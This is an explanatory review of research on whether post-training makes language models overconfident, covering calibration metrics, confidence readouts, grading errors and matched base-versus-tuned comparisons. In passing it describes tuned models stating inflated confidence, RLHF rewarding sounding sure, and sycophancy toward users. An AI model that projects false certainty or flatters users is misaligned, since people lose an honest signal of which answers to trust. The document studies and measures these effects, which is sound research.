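# Does gaining competence through post-training erode a language model's calibration?

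## What calibration, competence and post-training mean, and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and turns the base model into a tuned model that follows instructions, holds a conversation or works through a mathematics problem.

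Competence here means accuracy, or how often a model's answers are right on a stated task. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model, for example, gets right 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Base models often come close to this on multiple-choice questions, while tuned models are often more accurate but overconfident. Greater competence might itself erode calibration, or the damage might come from something that accompanies it, such as a particular method of training or measurement.

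Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found none. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, whose conclusions can depend on how each of them measures confidence, which metric they use and how they grade answers.

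### From base model to tuned model

Pre-training penalises the model at every token by

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69; one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. The cheapest policy over many examples is to give each continuation the probability with which it really occurs. Nothing here teaches the model to answer anyone. In an example from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about Germany, since lists of questions are a common kind of text.

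Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on different text. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to assign high probability to each token of those responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

Preference training works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model whose scores predict which one people will choose. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training raises the probability of those that score well:

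$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF rewards whatever the judges liked, which may include sounding sure as well as being right.

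Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses widens. In practice, Lambert writes, both probabilities often drop, with the rejected response dropping further, and it is unclear where the freed probability goes. Anyone who later reads confidence off the model's answer probabilities inherits that uncertainty.

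In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes RLVR as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. In the simplest version, a correct final number or code that passes its tests earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The reward is the same whether the model was nearly certain or guessed correctly. GRPO, a common algorithm for this stage, samples a group of answers to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, so many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

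Because reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts, some researchers describe it as sharpening, meaning that it moves probability towards answers the model already favoured without adding knowledge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." It is debatable how well this description fits large modern runs. Lambert thinks the view that post-training draws out what the base model already contains fits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models.

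Developers also combine these stages. InstructGPT went through SFT and then RLHF, while Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference training and RLVR. Several developers in 2026 train specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distil them into a single model. Comparing a base model with its released descendant therefore shows only the combined effect of several stages. Attributing a loss of calibration to one stage requires checkpoints from between the stages, which are public for Olmo 3 but not for the leading commercial models.

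### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

Write $c$ for the confidence a model attaches to an answer and $Y$ for the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every confidence $p$ that it uses. This is a property of a collection of answers, not of any single one, and it is a weaker property than it sounds. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard counterexample: a predictor that always reports the overall rate of success is perfectly calibrated. It also gives no hint about which answers to trust.

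That predictor lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the numerical values. Psychologists make the same distinction between discrimination and calibration when they study metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply the psychologists' terms to language models, using "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination and "metacognitive calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy.

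The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The best score is zero. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and because it uses absolute values, an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same score.

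For discrimination the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them does not change it.

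The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is $p$ and reports $r$, her expected penalty is $p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$. Its slope in $r$ is $2(r-p)$, which is zero only at $r = p$, where the penalty is smallest. Log loss, the penalty used in pre-training, is also proper. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not, because a model can drive it to zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

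### Two models, one hundred questions

Suppose Model A answers 100 questions, assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60 right. Model B answers the same questions and gets 70 right. It assigns 95% confidence to 70 of its answers, of which 60 are right, and 85% confidence to the other 30, of which 10 are right.

Model A's ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$.

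Model B's accuracy is 86% in the upper group, where its confidence is 95%, and 33% in the lower group, where its confidence is 85%. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of $0.7 \times 0.093 + 0.3 \times 0.517 \approx 0.22$. There are $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 of them, and the 800 ties count as half, so the AUROC is $(1{,}200 + 400)/2{,}100 \approx 0.76$. The Brier score is about 0.24.

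| | Model A | Model B | Model B, remapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 92% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 | about 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Model B is more accurate and discriminates better, but is worse calibrated. The Brier scores tie because Model B's miscalibration penalty offsets its gains in discrimination and accuracy. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy, plus a term $a(1-a)$ that depends only on overall accuracy $a$. For Model A the sum is $0 - 0 + 0.24$. For Model B it is roughly $0.086 - 0.058 + 0.21$.

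The last column shows what recalibration does. Replacing every 95% with 86% and every 85% with 33% removes Model B's calibration error without changing any answers. Its discrimination also stays the same, because the order of the confidences does not change. Temperature scaling, the simplest form of recalibration, divides the log-odds behind each confidence by one fitted number. It would not be enough here, because 85% has to become 33% and temperature scaling can move a confidence towards 50% but not across it. A mapping with both a slope and an offset would work. On real models, a single temperature can remove much of the calibration error, though *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) warns against treating low error after scaling as evidence of usefulness.

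We can't tell from a rise in ECE alone whether post-training only shifted the model's confidence scores or also changed their order. A correction fitted on questions with known answers undoes a shift, but no relabelling of the scores restores discrimination lost when their order changed.

### Five ways to read a confidence

All of these scores need a confidence for each answer, and a language model does not come with one agreed number.

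On multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure a model's confidence in an option by the probability it gives to that option's token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, list the options as (A), (B), (C) in the prompt and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters. Each option is then one token, and the model has all the options in its prompt before it chooses.

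Free-text answers have no such fixed set of options. One can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, usually taking the geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. But the probability of a particular wording is not the same as the probability that the answer is correct. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president, but they split the probability between them. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reviews work in which token probabilities appear well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but differ greatly from actual correctness on free-form answers.

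Sample agreement measures confidence in a way that doesn't depend on how an answer is worded. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share that agree as the measure of confidence. This takes more computing and requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It also measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Sharpening, which concentrates probability on the answers a model already favors, would raise agreement whether those answers are right or wrong.

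Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which the model first proposes an answer and then, in a second prompt, judges whether that answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "true". They found this harder for their models than ordinary true-or-false questions, because models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. Showing the model several other samples alongside the answer helped.

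Finally, one can ask the model for a number, as in "give the probability that your answer is correct." Like sample agreement, this needs only the model's written replies, and it is the closest of the five measures to what a user would see. But the numbers are coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that over 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale fell on three round values. The numbers can also leave out information present in the model's internal activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers at close to chance, while simple classifiers trained on those activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items.

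The readouts disagree because one measures how likely a wording is, another how stable an answer is, another how the model judges a claim it is shown, and another the confidence it states when asked. Even a single type of readout can give different values depending on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open tuned models on four question-answering datasets, for 20 settings in total. They held each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

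The answers were the same under both readings, but the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 settings by one reading and overconfident in all 20 by the other. The order of the confidences also changed, with average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702 throughout, so whether it discriminated better than the probabilities depended on the prompt, and the better measure clearly changed in 8 settings. Most of the difference between the readings came from the wording of the instruction. A plausible reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an unlikely opening even when the model is sure of the fact.

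Kim and Kang repeated the test on the base versions of their five models and found a weaker effect. ECE shifted clearly in 11 settings, compared with 19 for the tuned versions. Giving a base model and its tuned version the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### When better accuracy passes for better calibration

If a model attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer and its accuracy $a$ is below $q$, then $\mathrm{ECE} = q - a$. With confidence fixed at 95%, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers the ECE from 0.35 to 0.15 and the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.18. Both scores improve even though the model's confidence is unchanged and still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

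Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give this derivation and show that the effect is large in practice. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports the same pattern among reasoning models, which state high confidence almost regardless of the dataset. Kadavath and colleagues, however, saw no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. This is what one would expect when a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy on hard material.

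By default, Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In the example above, matching Model B to Model A's 60% accuracy raises Model B's ECE from 0.22 to about 0.31. They also compare models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and have both models rate a shared pool of answers. At least one of these three checks overturned the raw ECE ranking in 72% of 120 comparisons. That figure overstates how often the raw ranking is wrong, because three checks give three chances of a reversal. Restricting the comparison to questions with a shared outcome also has a drawback here, because it excludes the questions on which post-training turned a wrong answer into a right one.

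Post-training usually raises accuracy, which tends to lower an overconfident model's ECE even if the model has not become a better judge of its own answers. A drop in ECE after training is therefore only weak evidence of better judgement, while a rise despite higher accuracy is stronger evidence that training damaged calibration. If the model is underconfident, higher accuracy tends to raise ECE by widening the gap between accuracy and confidence.

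### When the marking is wrong

Every score above also depends on the answers being marked correctly. When there are thousands of free-text answers, a program marks them, and it may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others.

The clearest case comes from Cacioli, who ran four open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters or slightly fewer on 8,000 trivia and search-type questions at seven sampling temperatures, 224,000 trials in all. The aim was to measure metacognitive efficiency: how informative a model's confidence is, given how well it does the task. Psychologists usually compute this within signal detection theory, a framework for separating an observer's sensitivity from a general tendency to answer one way. They take the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$, where $d'$ is how well a person tells two alternatives apart and meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that would account for the person's confidence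 ratings. Open questions offer no such pair of alternatives, so Cacioli used a measure from information theory instead,

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})},$$

the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence removes. Confidence here was the length-normalised log-probability of the answer.

An earlier version of the study reported that, on the trivia questions, the models' ranking by efficiency was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy (a rank correlation of −1.00). Mistral got the fewest questions right but its confidence was the best guide to which of its answers to trust, while Gemma-2 got the most right and its confidence was the poorest guide. This seemed to directly support a trade-off between competence and self-knowledge.

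Scoring errors caused much of this. The scorer accepted only answers that matched a listed one exactly or nearly, so it rejected correct answers contained in longer sentences. A check against 1,200 human judgments showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that accepts any answer containing a listed one, which raised agreement with the human markers from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its efficiency rank fell from first to third of four. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on the trivia questions and fell to zero on the search questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. Even the −0.80 is weak evidence, since four models ranked at random would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time.

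Such a scorer can penalize a base model more than its tuned version, even though tuned models tend to be chattier. Repairing the scorer raised accuracy by 5.0 points for the base version of Llama 3 and by 4.1 for the tuned version, so the bias depended on how each model phrased its answers and not on whether it had been through post-training. The effect of the marking rule also depends on how confidence is read. When Kim and Kang switched from accepting contained answers to requiring exact matches, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.181 with token probabilities read after the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt.

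Some of the signal-detection study's findings held after the scorer was repaired. The informativeness of confidence still varied almost twofold across the four models, and it still predicted how much accuracy each gained by withholding the less confident half of its answers. Accuracy rose from 47.8% on all answers to 74.0% on the kept answers for Llama 3's base version, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. The new scores are also provisional, because human markers who checked further responses found that 18.4% of those the repaired scorer rejected were correct, and that this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

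## The case that post-training costs calibration

The simplest argument for a trade-off comes from asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions and comparing their accuracy and calibration. Researchers have done this with more than a dozen pairs, and calibration almost always gets worse after tuning, often while accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this will continue as long as developers optimise for accuracy alone.

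The comparisons are good evidence that post-training, as developers currently do it, damages calibration. They are much weaker evidence that the gain in competence itself causes the damage, so that no model can gain competence without losing calibration. One reason is that competence barely rose in several of the comparisons.

### GPT-4 and the first open comparisons

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which measured calibration on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after post-training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. OpenAI scored the probabilities of all four option letters, which usually gives a lower ECE than scoring only the chosen answer, because many wrong options correctly get a probability near zero. The 0.074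 is therefore not directly comparable with most later figures.

GPT-4 is the most-cited example of the trade-off between competence and calibration, but post-training hardly changed its exam results. On the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Post-training did bring a large improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

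*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared the open Llama and Llama 2 base models with their tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. Every tuned model had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model, at every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models' advantage in accuracy shrank as the models grew, and sometimes reversed.

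The base models' calibration depended on having worked examples in the prompt. Without them, a base model may not begin its reply with an option letter, so the letters get little probability and the model appears underconfident. Five examples largely fixed this, but they barely changed the calibration of the tuned models, which were overconfident with or without them.

He and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the probability of a response $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors:

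$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

Here $F$ is the format of the response, such as opening with an option letter. Worked examples mostly change $p(F \mid x)$, the probability that the model uses that format. Ordinary post-training also changes $p(y \mid x, F)$, the model's distribution over answers given that format, and this second change harms calibration.

To test this, they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers written as "(A)" or "(B)". One version learned only from the opening bracket, another only from the letter, and a third from both. On MMLU with no examples in the prompt, the bracket-only model came close to the accuracy and calibration that the base model had with five examples. The other two were overconfident. The experiment covered only one model and one narrow fine-tuning task, and free text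 has no equivalent of the bracket to separate format from answer. Still, the bracket-only model learned to respond more usefully with almost no loss of calibration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain from post-training reduces calibration.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the training itself. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs (passes through the data) on either Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. ECE generally rose with each epoch, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Alpaca harmed calibration more than the same amount of OpenAssistant data. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, harmed it much less than training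 all the weights.

Zhu and colleagues did not find a calibration loss in every run. One epoch on OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU, though further epochs reversed the gain. RLHF on the Alpaca model did not worsen calibration further, but that run used LoRA and began from a model that was already poorly calibrated. They suspect that Alpaca's repetitive content explains its effect on calibration, but they did not test diversity separately from the other differences between the two datasets. Their experiments do show that the size of the calibration loss depends heavily on choices that hardly affect accuracy.

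### Six model pairs on MMLU

These early studies left open whether the damage comes from the trained weights or from the chat format in which people usually test tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two by testing six base models with a plain prompt, then their tuned versions, first with the same prompt and then with their chat template. A chat template is the set of markers that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns.

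| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
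| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

*Accuracy for the tuned models is with the plain prompt.*

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the calibration loss therefore comes from the tuned weights.

This is good evidence for the modest claim. All six pairs, from three developers, moved in the same direction. The Brier score also got worse in all six, by 6.5 points on average with the plain prompt, because the increase in overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy. The most extreme case is the smaller Gemma model with its chat template. It got 58% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.42, the same as a model with that accuracy would have if it put 100% confidence in every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring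 all four options, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that and fits a score based on the chosen answer alone.

The evidence for the accuracy gains is weaker. Fifteen of the eighteen reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most runs used only 285 questions, or five per subject. At that size, the standard error of a single model's accuracy is almost 3 points, so the gains of 1 or 2 points for the larger Qwen and Gemma models could be noise. The base models also answered without worked examples, so some of their deficit may come from unfamiliarity with the format.

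ECE also rose when the team measured confidence without using option letters. They showed the model each of the four options as a proposed answer and asked for its confidence as P(True), as a percentage and on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". With the plain prompt, the tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model in all 18 comparisons. The average rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for P(True). The base models were already poor at stating confidence in numbers or words, and tuning raised their average ECE further, from 0.39 to 0.55 for percentages and from 0.34 to 0.45 for the verbal scale.

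### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then investigated why the chat template adds to the problem. They gave tuned models a question and a proposed answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. The effect also appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, with average confidence differences of 7.5 to 19.6 points. GPT-5.2 showed it on MMLU, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

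Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the readout, the total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with their users, would make the user's answers look better, which is the opposite of this result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats the presence of an answer in its own turn as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have written something else. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The researchers inserted every option, one at a time, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so position and wording may each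 contribute.

Whatever the explanation, moving the answer to the user's turn is an easy way to recover some calibration. It cut the average ECE for P(True) from 0.29 to 0.19, about halfway back to the base models' 0.10. On the verbal scale, it cut ECE from 0.50 to 0.24, better than the base models' 0.34. The weights were the same in both conditions, so at least part of the measured loss depends on how the model is prompted.

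### Confident errors on factual questions

The most dramatic figures come from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. It focused on wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, because a system that refers uncertain answers to a person would let these through.

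The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each. The tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many as their base models.

That multiplier combines two changes, which the underlying counts make it possible to separate:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers at 95%+ confidence | Share of those that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 2,475 → 5,499 | 96% → 75% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
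| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 1,935 → 6,908 | 97% → 74% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 1,444 → 5,592 | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 1,746 → 5,326 | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 2,831 → 8,788 | 96% → 77% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

*Each cell shows the base model and then the tuned model.*

Tuned models gave two to four times as many answers at this level of confidence, and a larger share of them were wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes more errors at high confidence if it gives more answers at high confidence, so the share of those answers that were right is the better guide. That share was 96% or 97% for the base models, about what the confidence implied, but between 74% and 89% for the tuned models. This is a serious loss of calibration, though smaller than "35 times" suggests.

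Mistakes in the automatic marking can't explain this result. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had produced them, and agreed with the marking on 493.

### Did accuracy fall?

In these results, accuracy fell by 7.6 to 10.7 points in every pair. Taken at face value, the models lost calibration without gaining any measured competence, so the results do not show a trade-off between the two.

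The fall may partly reflect how the models were prompted and marked. The base models were given two worked examples of replying with a bare name, while the tuned models got the same instruction in a chat prompt without examples. The marking program looked for a listed name in the text it extracted from each reply, so a tuned model could lose credit for an unusual phrasing or for declining to answer. The human check doesn't resolve this, because it covered only confident errors and left out more than 10,000 other answers marked wrong for each tuned model, which matter most for accuracy. Cacioli's faulty scorer shows how large such losses can be.

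The paper's appendix adds to the doubt. It breaks the results down by dataset for most of the same models, and there every tuned model is more accurate than its base model, by 9.4 to 14.5 points, so the two sets of results can't both describe the same runs. The counts of confident errors are also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues give 38, 23 and 63 in different places for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B alone. Confident errors rose several-fold after tuning in every version of the results, but there is little reason to trust the exact multipliers, and we can't tell from the study whether competence rose or fell.

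Their test of the chat format needs similar care. They gave three tuned models a bare prompt with no chat markers and compared each model's number of confident errors with its base model's. In the introduction they report that the tuned models still made 4.1 to 6.0 times as many. The detailed results give a range of 4.1 to 13.7, because Mistral-7B made 864 confident errors and its base made 63.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts suggest a larger role for the prompt. Mistral-7B went from 63 confident errors as a base model to 1,630 with the chat template, and the bare prompt removed about half of that increase. It removed two thirds of the increase for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. By their description, the bare prompt also differed from the base model's prompt, because it lacked the instruction and the two worked examples.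 Kim and Kang's experiment showed that such details can shift token probabilities a great deal, and these shifts matter more when the outcome is a count above a fixed threshold. The weights clearly contribute, since confident errors stayed well above the base level in all three models even with the bare prompt, but how much they contribute is uncertain.

### Where in training the confidence appears

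Huang and colleagues used public checkpoints to follow two models through post-training. In Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors rose at every stage, from 63 for the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length cannot explain the rise. Here too, the number of confident answers grew faster than their reliability fell. The share of answers with at least 95% confidence rose from 7% to 28%, while their accuracy fell from 96% to 92%, 88% and finally 87%.

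In the line from Mistral-7B to Zephyr, by contrast, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then jumped to 655 after DPO. The researchers attribute the fall to longer answers. The SFT model tended to reply in whole sentences, and any word with a common alternative lowers a sentence's average probability. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which compares answers by meaning rather than wording, likewise reports that the DPO model in a closely related Mistral line was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

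Some stages of post-training harm calibration more than others, and the most harmful stage differs between recipes. The stage-by-stage results cover confident errors but not overall accuracy, so they can't show whether the stages that added the most competence also harmed calibration the most.

### Repeated sampling and the view from inside the model

Huang and colleagues found that asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree often fails to catch confident errors. When they sampled ten new answers to questions that had produced such errors, 68.4% of the errors kept coming back. They report that semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among samples, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, almost chance, for tuned models.

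If that comparison is fair, the loss is more serious than a rise in ECE, because recalibration cannot restore lost discrimination. But the detailed results for tuned models cover only answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Among these, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Almost any confidence measure looks weaker in a group selected for high confidence, because the selection removes the easy cases, where the model is visibly unsure. Unless the 0.78 comes from a group selected in the same way, the drop overstates the effect of tuning. The entropy of the model's final output distribution did better even in this group, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

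The same study used the logit lens to examine how confident answers form inside the network. This technique applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would favour if processing stopped there. For confident answers, the eventual first token usually took a stable lead only in about the last 15% of layers. Its margin over the runner-up stayed near zero until then and rose above 4 logits within about three layers, making it more than 50 times as likely as the runner-up.

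Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to this late surge. However, they selected only answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, and among these the surge is much the same for right and wrong answers and for base and tuned models. The surge therefore describes what happens inside a model when it gives a confident answer, but doesn't explain why tuned models give so many more of them.

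When the models were confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer was rarely close to being their top choice. For Mistral-7B, its median rank was 42nd on PopQA, compared with 6th on the better-known facts of TriviaQA, so the model probably could not have recalled the answers to obscure questions. Simple classifiers trained on late-layer activations separated right from wrong confident answers about equally well before and after ten epochs of DPO (AUROC 0.81 and 0.80). Some information about correctness therefore survived the training, even though the output probabilities reflected it poorly.

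### What the pairs can show about cause

A tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so if the measurement is fair, any difference between the two is an effect of post-training. Comparing such matched pairs therefore gives much better evidence than comparing unrelated models. But post-training changes the format and style of answers, the training objective, the data and often the accuracy at the same time.

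If the gain in accuracy caused the loss of calibration, we would expect larger gains to go with larger losses. Across the six MMLU pairs, with the plain prompt, the correlation between the rise in accuracy and the rise in ECE is 0.36, but without the smaller Gemma model it is −0.54. Six pairs are too few for either correlation to mean much, and they are closer to three independent cases because pairs from the same developer share much of their training. The individual cases are still suggestive. Llama 3.1 70B gained 4.6 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 0.02, while Qwen3 4B gained 2.1 points and its ECE rose by 0.20. Both Llama models lost little calibration and both Gemma models lost a lot, which suggests that the loss depends on the developer's training recipe.

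Post-training can also worsen calibration without raising measured accuracy. This happened with GPT-4 on exams, with some of the larger Llama models, and with LLaMA-7B as it was trained repeatedly on the same instructions.

A defender of the strong claim can reasonably reply that MMLU and trivia questions mostly test knowledge from pre-training. Post-training adds the ability to follow instructions, stay on task and work through a problem, and a model can improve greatly at these while its trivia score stays flat. Gaining these abilities may erode calibration. None of the matched pairs can rule this out, because none of the studies measured these abilities alongside calibration. The bracket experiment is evidence against it, but only for a very simple skill.

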